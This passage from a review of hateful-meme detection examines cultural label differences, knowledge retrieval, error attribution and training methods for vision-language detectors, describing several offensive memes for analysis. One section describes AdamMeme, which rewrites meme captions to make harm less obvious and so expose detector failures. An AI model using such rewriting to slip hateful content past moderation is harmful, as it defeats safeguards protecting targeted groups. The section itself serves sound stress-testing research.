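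A gain from model-written background doesn't by itself show what detectors lack, because the larger model could have supplied a fact, a better reading of the picture, or a better sense of when a joke becomes an attack. KID's description-only control makes the better reading of the picture a less likely explanation, but it doesn't separate the other two. Verified background would help to separate them, as it would for ProKDA. A simpler test would replace the inserted facts with Gemini's bare answer, "hateful" or "harmless", and measure how much of the gain remains. This would take almost no extra work, because Gemini's verdicts had already been collected for comparison, both by Li and colleagues and by Brook and Markov.

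## Memes from other cultures and from after the training data

A language model's training data may contain little about some cultures, and it contains nothing about events after it was collected. A detector can also misjudge a meme by applying one country's idea of what is hateful to another country's jokes, and an encyclopedia can't correct that mistake.

### The same memes in five countries

For *Multi3Hate*, Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) showed the same memes to people in different countries. They took 300 English memes from a website where users add captions to templates, and machine-translated the captions into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. Two native speakers of each language corrected the translations. The memes are about religions, nationalities, ethnic groups, transgender people, feminism and the police.

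The 445 annotators came from the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China. They worked in their own languages and used the same United Nations definition of hate speech. At least five people from each country labelled each meme, and the majority decided that country's label.

The Americans labelled 51 percent of the memes hateful, the Mexicans 55, the Germans 59, the Indians 60 and the Chinese 63. On average, a pair of countries gave the same label to 74 percent of the memes. The United States and Germany agreed most often (78 percent), and the United States and India least often (67 percent). All five countries agreed on only 44 percent of the memes.

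Some of this disagreement has nothing to do with countries. When Bui and colleagues drew random groups of five annotations from all the countries combined, two such groups agreed on 79 percent of the memes on average. Agreement was only five points lower between the typical pair of countries, but twelve points lower between the United States and India.

### An unknown reference or a different norm

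One of the memes is a joke about arriving just in time for New Year in Cologne. Only the German annotators labelled it hateful. After New Year's Eve 2015, Cologne recorded about 1,200 criminal complaints, nearly half of them for sexual offences, and the events set off a dispute about refugee policy. Anyone who has never heard of that night will read the caption as a remark about a party. A one-sentence explanation might have changed the label in the other four countries, although nobody tested this.

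Such an explanation would probably help less with the memes about transgender people, because people can understand a joke and still disagree about whether it is an attack. The American and Chinese labels for these memes matched only 42 percent of the time, though this figure comes from just three templates.

Bui and colleagues asked seven people with ties to both the United States and India to explain the memes on which the two countries disagreed, then sorted the explanations into themes.

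| Reason for the disagreement | Share of explanations (%) |
|---|---|
| Sensitivity about minority groups, or social norms and values | 53.6 |
| Historical and political context, or a stereotype that does not exist in one country | 31.0 |
| Ambiguity or personal preference | 10.3 |
| Language errors | 5.2 |

The second row is the category closest to missing background knowledge. By this count, different norms caused more of the disagreement than unfamiliar references did. However, people asked to explain a disagreement usually find a cultural reason. The random groups disagreed on 21 percent of the memes and the two countries on 33 percent, so ordinary differences between annotators probably account for more than a tenth of the cases.

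Retrieved facts can help a detector with the Cologne meme. But where the countries apply different norms, the platform has to choose whose judgement to follow before anyone can say whether the detector is right.

### Whose labels the models matched

Bui and colleagues also gave the memes to five large vision-language models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, without training or examples. They tested every model in all five languages, with and without a typed copy of the caption. The models' answers matched the American labels best in 42 of the 50 combinations and the Indian labels worst in 30. On the English memes, GPT-4o's answers matched 75.8 percent of the American labels, 72.2 percent of the German, 69.2 percent of the Mexican, 68.7 percent of the Chinese and 63.1 percent of the Indian.

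A model can agree more with American labels than with Indian or Chinese ones just by flagging few memes, because the American annotators flagged the fewest. A program that called every meme harmless would match 49 percent of the American labels, 40 percent of the Indian and 37 percent of the Chinese. InternVL2 came close to these figures, with 48.4, 43.2 and 40.9 percent, when it received the Hindi memes without typed captions. GPT-4o's gap between American and Indian labels is 12.7 points, compared with nine for that program, so flagging few memes can't fully explain its results.

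Telling a model which country to consider did not help. When the prompt for the German memes mentioned Germany, GPT-4o's agreement with the German labels fell by 2.0 points and Qwen2-VL's by 2.4, though neither change was statistically significant. Writing the prompt in a country's language also made no significant difference to agreement with that country's labels.

Fine-tuning worked better. The table shows how often the smaller Qwen2-VL-7B matched each country's labels, in percent, after training on different sets of labels.

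| Labels used for training | American | German | Mexican | Indian | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.4 | 67.2 | 68.2 | 62.3 | 65.3 |
| American | 71.5 | 69.8 | 70.9 | 65.9 | 66.9 |
| Indian | 69.5 | 72.1 | 71.0 | 69.4 | 71.8 |
| The same country's | 71.5 | 74.1 | 72.3 | 69.4 | 71.9 |

Training on American labels raised the model's match with Indian labels by 3.6 points, and training on Indian labels raised it by 7.1. About half of the gain therefore came from practice at the task, which any country's labels provided. The rest is evidence that a model can learn what a particular group considers hateful without added facts about the memes. This evidence is weak, because the 300 memes use only 45 templates and Bui and colleagues don't report keeping the training templates out of the test data.

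### Local memes in six languages

All the memes in Multi3Hate were originally in English, and its makers removed wordplay because it is hard to translate, so the collection leaves out many jokes that people write for their own country. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026, a different group from the developers of PatMD) instead used existing collections in six languages.

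| Language | Collection | Memes | Labelled hateful (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Prop2Hate | 3,061 | 13.0 |
| Bengali | BHM | 6,852 | 37.3 |
| English | Hateful Memes | 5,029 | 36.0 |
| German | GerMemeHate | 179 | 58.1 |
| Italian | DANKMEMES | 1,000 | 50.0 |
| Spanish | DIMEMEX | 2,263 | 17.1 |

Another 20.9 percent of the memes in the Spanish collection are labeled inappropriate. Wang and colleagues describe all six collections as native, but Bui and colleagues say the German one consists of translated captions from Facebook's Hateful Memes.

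The study tested seven general vision-language models with prompts in English and in the language of the meme. Each model worked either zero-shot or *one-shot*, here meaning one labelled example for each label. Two native speakers of each language chose examples typical of local memes. The scores below are macro-F1 out of 100, averaged over the six languages.

| Model | Zero-shot, English prompt | Zero-shot, native prompt | One-shot, English prompt | One-shot, native prompt |
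|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66.3 | 67.1 | 66.5 | 68.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.1 | 55.3 | 65.7 | 65.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 57.4 | 54.9 | 65.2 | 61.3 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 52.2 | 49.2 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| CogVLM2, Chinese version | 48.2 | 28.7 | 43.5 | 52.8 |
| CogVLM2, English version | 48.1 | 30.2 | 53.4 | 52.4 |
| InstructBLIP | 31.4 | 38.6 | 58.3 | 59.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that prompts in the native language and one-shot learning both improve detection significantly. Their scores don't support this for native prompts alone, which made five of the seven models worse in the zero-shot test. Gemini's small improvement depends on its German results. Its German score and error rates fit a test on exactly 19 memes, not 179, and a single meme changed that score by 7.3 points. Without German, native prompts lower Gemini's average from 66.8 to 66.4.

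Every model did better with a native-language prompt and examples than with the zero-shot English prompt. Six models gained two to five points, and InstructBLIP gained 28.

These gains may have little to do with culture. The two versions of CogVLM2 had identical zero-shot scores with native prompts in Bengali, German and Italian, and those scores are almost exactly what they would get by calling every meme hateful. An example could help such a model simply by showing it how to use the labels.

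GPT-4o mini's results on Arabic memes show a similar effect. With an English prompt and no examples, it flagged 22 percent of the harmless memes and missed 14 percent of the hateful ones. With an Arabic prompt, it flagged 57 percent and missed 7 percent. Adding examples to the Arabic prompt changed these rates to 10 and 36 percent. Each change made one kind of error rarer and the other more common, as happens when a detector becomes more or less likely to answer "hateful". The examples also included only one meme per label, which can't supply the background for hundreds of others.

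The scores are also a poor way to compare a model's knowledge of different cultures, because the meme collections differ in subject, labelling rule and difficulty. For example, these differences could affect the gap between Gemini's scores of 75.6 on the Arabic memes and 65.0 on the English ones, both with the English zero-shot prompt.

Wang and colleagues also tested PromptHate and Pro-Cap, two specialised detectors, after fine-tuning them on one language at a time. PromptHate transferred fairly well between related languages such as Spanish and Italian, but much worse between distant ones.

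### Translating a meme before judging it

Wang and colleagues tested how well models detect hateful memes with translated captions, because many platforms could save effort by translating every caption into English and using one detector. They used Google Translate to translate the captions in each collection into the other languages, and every model did best with the original captions. The paper shows the drops in performance in heatmaps and does not state an average.

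In one Arabic meme, someone in a lovers' quarrel complains that the other person has put them off girls. A model flagged the meme as an attack on women because its literal translation contains the words "hate girls". The missing background is that Arabic speakers understand this common phrase as exaggeration, and that the verb is weaker than the English "hate".

Native speakers also rated how well translation into English preserved the meaning, on a four-level scale.

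| Translation into English from | Average rating for meaning |
|---|---|
| German | 4.00 |
| Arabic | 3.75 |
| Italian | 3.11 |
| Bengali | 3.00 |
| Spanish | 2.89 |

Detection got worse even for languages with high ratings, so lost meaning may not be the only cause. The picture still contained the original text, so the models received a caption in one language and an image with words in another. A test that also replaced the words in the picture would show how much this mismatch matters.

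Wang and colleagues argue that their results show models converging towards Western safety norms. The Arabic meme is weak evidence for this, because the model was judging a bad translation and could have reached the right answer under the same norms with a better one. The collections also lack labels from several countries for the same memes, so we can't tell from the scores whose norms a model follows. Multi3Hate has such labels and gives better evidence of an American bias, at least in models from 2024.

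Neither study added background to the memes. Wang and colleagues leave retrieval from cultural knowledge bases to future work, so their results don't show whether it would help.

### A Chinese pun that every model missed

Lu and colleagues, who made ToxiCN MM, did test added background on Chinese memes, using a detector called MKE (Multimodal Knowledge Enhancement). For each meme, GPT-4 explains the caption, focusing on features of the Chinese language, and then describes the picture, focusing on Chinese culture. MKE uses attention to relate the caption to each of these texts, averages the results with the original caption, and adds the embedding of the picture. A classifier then makes the decision.

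Lu and colleagues tried this with two underlying classifiers. The table gives macro-F1 for a Chinese version of CLIP, which was the better of the two at telling harmful memes from harmless ones. "Type of harm" means choosing among harmless and four kinds of harm.

| Version | Harmful or not | Type of harm |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP alone | 79.54 | 57.85 |
| With the explanation of the caption | 79.89 | 59.23 |
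| With the description of the picture | 80.07 | 59.24 |
| With both (MKE) | 80.23 | 61.47 |
| GPT-4 alone, zero-shot | 70.11 | 43.89 |

The added text barely improved the basic decision but raised the score for identifying the type of harm by 3.6 points. Lu and colleagues used test-set results to choose the best version of each trained model, so all the scores except GPT-4's are probably a little too high. KID later improved scores on both tasks by about three points by inserting facts.

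One meme in the collection shows a banana with a dog's head and a Chinese caption that literally means "dog-banana". The caption sounds like a word for barking, and the meme insults somebody by comparing what they say to it. GPT-4 described the picture correctly and noted that the caption might be slang, but it explained the meme as a playful mixture of a dog and a banana. All the models listed for this example, including MKE, missed the insult.

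The picture makes this pun harder to detect because it illustrates the literal words, so better image recognition would not help. A detector could convert the caption to its pronunciation and look for similar-sounding words, or search the web for the exact phrase. GPT-4's remark about slang could trigger that search, but a language model that confidently took the caption literally would not trigger it.

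Even people familiar with Chinese memes found the labelling rules hard to apply. Lu and colleagues chose annotators partly by a questionnaire about meme culture, but the annotators matched only 63 percent of the researchers' labels in the first training round. By the third round, they matched 78 percent. Discussing the rules and difficult cases may have taught them some of the memes' references, but it probably also changed what they counted as harmful.

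### Similar memes in Bengali

Tanvir and Alam (2026), in *Retrieval Augmented Enhanced Dual Co-Attention Framework*, took a different approach for Bengali and retrieved labelled memes instead of facts. Their detector encodes the picture with CLIP and the caption with a multilingual language model. It then combines a trained classifier's probabilities with those from the labels of similar memes:

final = 0.6 × classifier + 0.4 × neighbours

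The researchers reported results with and without retrieval, but they did not remove the system's parts one by one. The scores are macro-F1 out of 100, except in the last column, which gives F1 for the rarest target, people from a particular place.

| Version | Hateful or not | Kind of target | Rarest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 78 | 71 | 44 |
| Neighbours alone | 77 | 73 | 60 |
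| Both | 79 | 74 | 56 |

The uncertainty is about 1.3 points either way in the first column and more than three in the second, so chance could explain both improvements from adding neighbours to the classifier. Only 11 test memes have the rarest target. LLaVA scored 39 on identifying the kind of target when given retrieved captions and labels, up from 26 with random examples. Its score on identifying whether a meme was hateful rose only from 53 to 54.

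The training data is another reason for doubt. Tanvir and Alam added 2,233 memes from a second Bengali collection about aggression, and their totals imply that all of these went into the hateful class, while the number of harmless memes stayed at 4,485. If memes from the second collection have a recognisable style or subject, the detector could learn to identify their source instead of hate.

One meme in the test set is a joke about how expensive BRAC University in Bangladesh is, and it is labelled as hate towards an organisation. A detector could look up the university in an encyclopedia, but the Facebook definition would allow a joke about fees. Labelled examples of similar memes are more useful here because they reflect the Bengali annotators' broader rule.

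### Memes newer than the model

A meme's meaning can change over time as much as it can between cultures. Before the events at the end of 2015, a caption about New Year in Cologne would have been harmless in Germany too. A model trained before then would not have learned to connect the caption with refugees.

None of the four studies above divides its memes by date, so their scores can't show how quickly a detector becomes less accurate over time. PatMD's test on political memes from 2025 comes closer, but without a matching set of older memes, it doesn't show whether the newer ones were harder.

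A direct test would compare a model's performance on memes from before and after its training ended, covering similar subjects and labeled by the same people. Researchers could test both sets with and without verified background. If the newer memes were harder only without the background, missing knowledge would be the likely cause. If they were still harder with it, the reason might be a new visual style or a more difficult sample.

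The totals that Zannettou and colleagues recorded imply that Know Your Meme was gaining several hundred entries a month, which is some evidence of how fast memes in general appear. Most of these entries had nothing to do with hate, and some may have described older memes. The count also leaves out cases where an existing image took on a new meaning, as Pepe the Frog did.

Lu and colleagues plan to add memes to ToxiCN MM every year. This would help with slang that lasts, but a pun on this week's news could spread and disappear between two updates. By the time a meme enters a test collection, newer models may also have trained on web pages that explain it, so they could score better on it than on newly posted memes.

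### What has to change when a new reference appears

The approaches differ mainly in how soon they can use new information.

| Source of knowledge | What has to change | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The detector's own training | Developers train the model again on newer data | The next event is missing again |
| Background from a larger model | Developers switch to a newer model | The newer model also has a cut-off date |
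| Knowledge graph | Somebody adds the entry and its links | The software fails to connect the meme with the entry |
| Template collection | Somebody adds the image and explains its use | The entry omits a hateful use |
| Labelled memes | A moderator labels a first example | The search fails to match it with later memes |
| Live search | Somebody publishes a page about the reference | The query misses the page, or the page is misleading |

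A live search can find a major news event within hours, but may find nothing about slang that a small group uses in private. As soon as a moderator recognises such slang, a labelled example can help detect it, but only if the embeddings place related memes close together, as in Mei and colleagues' database-swapping experiment. An embedding model from before 2016 might place the Cologne meme among jokes about parties. A moderator's label on one copy would then catch reposts of the same picture but could miss a new joke about that night.

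Only training on labelled memes teaches a detector a country's norms as well as facts. A platform could therefore share one source of facts across all countries and keep separate labels for each. It could then give every detector the background to the Cologne meme but judge the transgender memes by local rules, if it decided that local rules should apply.

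## Measuring how many errors come from missing knowledge

A detector that labels the Anne Frank meme harmless may have misread the picture, lacked information about her, had that information but failed to connect it with the caption, or interpreted the joke correctly but applied a rule that permits it. The label is the same in all four cases, so researchers have to ask the model further questions or change its input to find the cause.

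### Four causes of a wrong label

The table gives a question that could reveal each cause in this meme, with invented answers.

| Cause | Question to the model | Answer that points to this cause |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading the image or text | What does the picture show, and what does the caption say? | A boy in a kitchen, with a caption about glass |
| Lacking a fact | Who is this, and what happened to her? | A girl I can't identify |
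| Having the fact but not combining it with the meme | What does the caption mean with this picture? | Anne Frank has noticed a gas leak |
| Applying a different labelling rule | Is this hate speech? | No, it jokes about the Holocaust but attacks nobody alive today |

Failing to recognise a face could count as either misreading the image or missing knowledge. If a model correctly describes a smiling girl but can't name her, it makes sense to count the error as missing knowledge, because her name isn't visible in the picture.

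Testing a model's knowledge only by asking it questions can be misleading. Asking how Anne Frank died gives the model a name it may not have identified on its own. A model asked to explain its label can also write a plausible explanation that had no influence on that label. Changing the input and counting the errors avoids both problems.

### The same memes with four inputs

Researchers could give one model the same memes four times, with different added text each time. For the Anne Frank meme, the texts might look like this.

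| Input | Added text |
|---|---|
| Meme alone | None |
| Irrelevant text of equal length | The Heard and McDonald Islands lie in the southern Indian Ocean and belong to Australia. Penguins and seals breed there, but no people live there permanently. |
| Verified background | The picture shows Anne Frank, a Jewish girl who died in a Nazi concentration camp. The Nazis murdered Jews with gas and burned bodies in ovens. |
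| Verified background and interpretation | The same background, followed by: The caption uses the smell of gas from an oven to refer to these murders. |

A person has to check the background and the interpretation, and neither can include a judgment about whether the meme is hateful. Adding irrelevant text measures the effect of a longer prompt, but it doesn't control for words such as "Nazi", which could make a model answer "hateful" regardless of the caption. A stricter control would add facts about another event from the same period.

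The test also needs harmless memes with the same kinds of background text. Without them, any text that made the model more likely to call a meme hateful would seem to help. For example, a harmless version with the same portrait and a caption about keeping a diary should also come with facts about Anne Frank.

### An invented example with 200 errors

Suppose a model labels 1,000 memes and gets 200 wrong without added text. All the numbers in this example are invented.

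| Added text | Errors | Net errors removed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 0 |
| Irrelevant text | 195 | 5 |
| Verified background | 155 | 45 |
| Verified background and interpretation | 85 | 115 |

The last column shows net figures because added text can also make correct answers wrong. Adding the background removes a net 45 errors, but adding irrelevant text removes a net five, so five of the 45 may have nothing to do with the background's content. That leaves 40 errors, or 20 percent of the original 200, attributable to missing knowledge.

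Adding the interpretation removes another 70 errors, or 35 percent. On those memes, the model had the facts in its input but didn't infer the joke from them. The remaining 85 errors could come from misreading, a different labelling rule or wrong labels in the dataset. Researchers could separate these causes by adding the written labelling rule and a correct description of the picture to the input.

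*Labels or Input?* (Singh, Jaidka and Mukerjee, 2025) shows one way to vary the rule, using two prompts. One contains only the question of whether a meme is hateful, and the other defines kinds of hate such as misogyny, xenophobia and political hate. Each prompt is tested with a yes-or-no answer and with a score from 0 to 9, so the effect of each choice can be measured. Neither prompt adds facts about a particular meme. But the definitions have to match the dataset, and the Facebook definition of hate doesn't protect political opinions. A prompt that mentions political hate could therefore cause new errors on the Facebook memes used in the paper.

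Even in a test of 1,000 memes, chance makes the 20 percent uncertain. Suppose that, compared with irrelevant text, the background corrects 70 answers and spoils 30. The approximate 95 percent range for the net gain is

40 ± 2 × √(70 + 30)

or 20 to 60 errors. Missing knowledge could then account for anything from 10 to 30 percent of the original errors.

### Why the order changes the shares

Missing knowledge accounts for 20 percent in this example partly because the background was added before the interpretation. Suppose researchers reverse the order, and the interpretation alone removes a net 105 errors. Adding the background then removes only 10 more, for the same total of 115, so missing knowledge accounts for 5 percent.

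The two results differ because an interpretation usually contains some of the facts. A model given the interpretation that the caption refers to the murder of Jews no longer needs information about who Anne Frank was. Some errors also have two causes, since a model may lack a fact and be unable to use it even when it is provided.

One solution is to average over both orders, a method known as the Shapley value. After subtracting the effect of irrelevant text, the background removes 40 errors in one order and 10 in the other, for an average of 25, or 12.5 percent. This divides the credit evenly, but it isn't a true share, because an error with two causes can't belong to only one of them. Reporting both results, 20 and 5 percent, would be more informative.

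### Background that already explains the joke

Verified background can also contain part of the meme's interpretation. The text about Anne Frank mentions gas and ovens because its writer had already understood the caption. A writer who saw only her portrait would probably mention her diary, the hiding place in Amsterdam and Bergen-Belsen, none of which explains the reference to gas.

Researchers could reduce this problem by having one person write background for the picture without seeing the caption, and another write background for the caption without seeing the picture. The second person might explain that gas companies add an odorant to household gas. The number of errors this background removes would be a cautious estimate of how many come from missing knowledge. Background written by someone who has seen the whole meme would give a higher estimate.

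Writing the background for each part of a meme separately also helps with benign confounders. The hateful and harmless versions would share the background for the part they have in common, so the model couldn't use that background to tell which version was hateful.

The interpretation can also reveal whether the meme is hateful. If it calls the caption a joke about the Holocaust, the model has little left to decide under the Facebook definition. Some of the 70 errors in the example might therefore come from the labelling rule.

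### M-QUEST and its questions on background knowledge

M-QUEST, the benchmark by De Giorgis and colleagues, has 609 multiple-choice questions that test understanding of 307 memes from the Facebook collection. About half the questions concern toxicity, their term for hate, abuse, propaganda and other harm. The rest cover nine other dimensions of meaning, including background knowledge, which has 35 questions. Each question has four options, so guessing should give 25 percent accuracy.

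Eight open vision-language models, tested zero-shot, had overall accuracies ranging from 13.2 to 86.4 percent. The table shows their accuracy, in percent, on the two groups of questions.

| Model | Toxicity | Other nine dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| BLIP2-Flan-T5-xl | 14.7 | 14.7 |
| InstructBLIP-Vicuna-7B | 22.8 | 17.8 |
| LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna | 50.2 | 40.2 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | 54.7 | 70.4 |
| Pixtral-12B | 72.0 | 54.7 |
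| Qwen2-VL-7B | 84.4 | 94.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 86.6 | 94.7 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 80.1 | 95.3 |

De Giorgis and colleagues plot the scores for each dimension but don't give the numbers. They describe several of the best models as very accurate or perfect on background knowledge. The Qwen models were weaker on toxicity and on the overall intent of a meme, which require inferring something the meme doesn't state. This suggests the better models have the relevant knowledge but fail when they have to use it.

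However, the model Qwen3-VL-8B listed the background to each meme and then wrote the questions, the correct answers and the wrong options, which limits what the questions can test. If it didn't know a reference, it was unlikely to write a good question about it. Fourteen people checked the results and accepted the toxicity question and answer for only 307 of 1,000 memes. They probably rejected many of the memes that Qwen3-VL-8B had misunderstood, leaving a benchmark of memes it could explain.

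The same model then scored highest on the test's nine dimensions, closely followed by two older Qwen models. The best model from another family scored 70.4 percent. The Qwen models may share knowledge or tendencies that make one another's questions easy.

The wording of a question can also reveal the reference. In one question, the model is given Meghan Markle's name and has to choose what a phrase implies about her, so it can answer without recognising her. Choosing the right explanation from four options is also easier than producing it unaided. With only 35 background questions, one answer changes the score by almost three percentage points.

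Qwen3-VL-8B's errors on toxicity are more informative because the model had written the correct answers itself, and people had accepted them. It still answered about 61 of the 307 questions wrong. When it wrote the answers, its input included its own notes on the meme, which it didn't have during the test. Since it had been able to produce the necessary information, these errors point to a failure to use knowledge. Ambiguous options could also explain some of them.

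Small differences between the scores deserve little weight, because for three models the overall accuracy lies outside the range of the two scores it should combine. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, for example, scores 86.6 percent on toxicity and 94.7 percent on the other dimensions, but 86.4 percent overall.

### Letting a model reason before it answers

If models often have the relevant fact but don't use it, more reasoning should reduce their errors. *Can Thinking Models Think to Detect Hateful Memes* tested this by asking models for a label directly and then asking again with *chain-of-thought* prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before giving a label. The second prompt adds no facts about the meme. The test set has 2,000 memes, of which 1,250 are harmless, so a program that labeled every meme harmless would be 62.5 percent accurate.

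| Model | Accuracy, direct (%) | Accuracy, with reasoning (%) | Macro-F1, direct | Macro-F1, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-11B | 64.2 | 60.0 | 54.7 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 65.2 | 65.5 | 65.2 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, ordinary | 63.0 | 65.3 | 63.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B, trained to reason | 65.6 | 70.2 | 65.2 | 69.4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 71.3 | 74.1 | 70.0 | 71.9 |

The table leaves out Llama 4 Scout, the sixth model, because its published scores are impossible on this test set. Its macro-F1 of 58.0 and weighted F1 of 71.0 would require an F1 of 110 on the harmless memes, above the maximum of 100.

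Reasoning reduced GPT-4.1's errors by 10 percent, from about 574 to 518, and cut errors by 13 percent for the Qwen model trained to reason. Most of the improvement across models came from missing fewer hateful memes. These percentages are a rough minimum for the share of errors in which the model had enough information but didn't use it, since writing out the reasoning doesn't guarantee a correct interpretation. But some of the change could come from a greater tendency to answer "hateful".

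The researchers then trained the reasoning version of Qwen3-VL-8B in two stages. It first learned from correct labels and explanations. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, it wrote 16 answers for each meme, and training made the better ones more likely. The strength of this effect depends on how an answer compares with the rest of the group:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

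Half of the maximum reward was for the correct format, and 40 percent was for the correct label. The remaining 10 percent was for a suitable length and similarity to a reference explanation.

| Training data for the first stage | Accuracy after the first stage (%) | Accuracy after reinforcement learning (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Labels and explanations | 77.0 | 80.4 |
| Also the target and type of attack | 78.1 | 81.1 |
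| Also reasoning by GPT-4.1 | 79.2 | 81.2 |

GPT-4.1's reasoning could have taught the smaller model new references, but it improved the final result by only 0.1 points, or two memes. Even the earlier gain of 1.1 points is hard to interpret, because the model that learned from this reasoning had three extra passes through the training data and GPT-4.1 had received the correct labels. The reference explanations in all three versions may also contain background knowledge, so the experiment doesn't rule out that the model needed new facts.

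### Teaching the labelling rule

*ExPO-HM* tests a method closer to how platforms train moderators. It turns the annotation guidelines into a policy manual that describes the protected groups and the types of attack, and it trains Qwen2.5-VL-7B in three steps. None of these steps adds background about individual memes.

1. The model receives each meme with the manual and learns to name the type of attack or the group under attack.
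2. In the first half of reinforcement learning, it continues with these detailed questions. In the second half, the developers mix them equally with the question of whether a meme is hateful.
3. During reinforcement learning, an extra reward encourages the model to be confident when its answer is correct and uncertain when it is wrong.

The extra reward uses the *entropy* of the decision after the model has written its explanation:

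H = − Σ over possible decisions d, of p(d) × log p(d)

Here p(d) is the probability of decision d. If "hateful" has a probability of 0.99, the entropy is low and the model is confident. A confident answer earns 0.2 points if it is correct and loses 0.05 if it is wrong. The table shows how the scores on Hateful Memes changed as the developers added each part.

| Training | Macro-F1, hateful or not | Micro-F1, type of attack |
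|---|---|---|
| Detailed labels, then ordinary reinforcement learning | 74.5 | 61.2 |
| With the policy manual | 75.8 | 70.8 |
| Also with detailed questions first | 78.4 | 74.3 |
| Also with the reward for well-placed confidence | 81.1 | 75.6 |

Direct fine-tuning without explanations scored 75.0 on the first task, so the full method gained about six points without retrieving any facts. The manual accounted for 1.3 of those points on the basic decision, but it added almost 10 points on identifying the type of attack. This suggests that knowing the rule helps a model more in classifying an attack than in noticing one.

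The developers also compared different material for the first step, keeping the later reinforcement learning the same. The model scored 81.1 with the manual, 79.2 with the human explanations from HatReD, which often state the missing reference, and 73.5 with only the labels "hateful" and "harmless". The human explanations might be expected to do best if missing facts were the main obstacle, but their score could have been lowered because they cover only hateful memes or because their style differs from the model's own writing.

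One of the corrected memes shows a wheelchair and relies on the "vegetable" insult. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model described the caption as inoffensive wordplay. The full version used the same underlying model and had no source to consult, but it recognised the insult. Its training may have taught it to apply slang the underlying model had already learned, or similar memes in the training data may have taught it the slang.

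Another meme labels a picture of dogs "a group of men". The full version classified it as hateful, which matched the human label, but its explanation gave prejudice against animals as one reason. A correct label can therefore come from flagging comparisons with animals rather than from applying the rule correctly.

Human raters found that the model's decision followed from its explanation in 96 percent of cases after ordinary reinforcement learning and in all cases with the full method. When these models are wrong, the explanation usually already contains the mistake.

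### Making the same meme harder to recognise

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *AdamMeme*, look for a model's weaknesses by rewriting memes. They start with memes from HarMeme, Hateful Memes and MAMI. The model being tested produces its own answers, and GPT-4o performs every other step.

1. GPT-4o sorts the memes by type of harm, such as racism, and writes a sentence about the false belief behind each one.
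2. It drafts three analyses of a meme and turns them into a reference answer.
3. The tested model analyses the meme, and GPT-4o scores its answer from 1 to 10. A score below 4 counts as a failure.
4. GPT-4o rewrites the caption to make the harm less obvious but keeps the picture and the false belief. The test then repeats with the new version.

The failure rates of the 11 models ranged from 2.2 percent for GPT-4o to 54.1 percent for Qwen-VL-Chat. Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which many of the detectors above use, had a failure rate of 20.6 percent. Adding the rewritten memes raised every model's average failure rate by 1.5 to 4.7 percentage points.

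In one example, GPT-4o recognised a joke about sexual abuse of a goat when the caption used an explicit word, but missed it when the caption was rewritten without that word. The picture and the joke were the same, so the model had relied on the wording. The test doesn't show whether the model didn't know that goats often appear in such jokes or knew but failed to use that knowledge. Giving it a sentence about the convention would have helped to answer that.

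GPT-4o's low failure rate partly reflects its agreement with itself, because it wrote the reference answers and graded the results. When Chen and colleagues asked people to score more than 600 answers, the people found failures in 20.0 percent, while GPT-4o found them in 24.0 percent. The test also contains only memes that GPT-4o considers harmful, so it can't measure how often a model wrongly flags harmless ones.

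### Error analyses without counts

These studies measure how often models fail but don't count how many errors have each cause. *ExPO-HM* comes closest. It analyzes the errors that its full method shares with ordinary reinforcement learning and describes two groups, memes that need several steps of inference and memes that need outside knowledge or subtle links between their parts. It gives no number for either group, and the second combines missing facts with a failure to connect them.

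None of its three examples is a clear case of a missing fact. One is the potato meme, which an encyclopedia would not explain. Another links the September 11 attacks to immigration. Models of this size have almost certainly learned about the attacks, but they failed to recognise the hostility towards immigrants. In the third, the models read "trash" as a general political metaphor and overlooked the people in the picture.

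Bui and colleagues did count reasons, but for disagreements between American and Indian annotators rather than for a detector's errors.

Counting how many of a detector's errors come from missing knowledge would require the model's explanation and its answers to separate questions about the picture, the reference and the rule. At least two people should independently assign one or more causes to each error, because one person might attribute the September 11 example to missing knowledge and another to a failure of inference.

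### Larger models and refusals

Most of the evidence comes from models with about 7 or 8 billion parameters, which have learned fewer facts than the largest ones. In *AdamMeme*, the failure rate of LLaVA-v1.6 fell from 37.1 percent with 7 billion parameters to 18.7 percent with 34 billion. In *ExPO-HM*, macro-F1 on Hateful Memes rose from 74.7 with 3 billion parameters to 81.1 with 7 billion. Larger models also tend to read pictures and reason better, so these results don't show how much of the improvement came from extra facts.

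Larger models don't always do better. Chen and colleagues found that Doubao-Pro failed on 47.6 percent of the memes, while its smaller version, Doubao-Lite, failed on 28.0 percent. In *Can Thinking Models Think to Detect Hateful Memes*, GPT-4.1 reached 74.1 percent accuracy with reasoning, while the much smaller Qwen model reached 81.2 percent after training on the task. GPT-4.1 probably knew more of the references, but Qwen had trained on thousands of examples of how the dataset's annotators applied their rule.

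GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the results for it and GPT-4o are a poor guide to how often the strongest models of late 2026 lack a fact. Newer models should know more, so the share of errors from missing knowledge will probably fall for older and widely discussed references. It could remain high for slang or events that appeared after the models were trained.

Refusals make the strongest models harder to test. ExPO-HM left out OpenAI's reasoning models because the service blocked more than 30 percent of requests. Chen and colleagues couldn't fully test Claude and Gemini because the models often refused to analyse harmful memes. Dropping refused memes from a score may remove the most openly hateful ones. Counting every refusal as "hateful" gives the model credit for an answer it didn't give. Researchers should therefore report refusals separately.

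### Missing facts or failure to use them

The published comparisons change different things, and none includes all four inputs from the proposed test.

| Comparison | What it changes | What it can show about missing facts |
|---|---|---|
| KID's description with and without inserted facts | Facts, along with any interpretation or opinion in them | The closest test, but it doesn't isolate facts |
| Brook and Markov's classifier with and without Gemini's background | Facts, interpretation and details of the picture | Whether the mixture helps |
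| ProKDA with and without training on background | Facts, interpretation and exposure to the labels | Whether the mixture helps |
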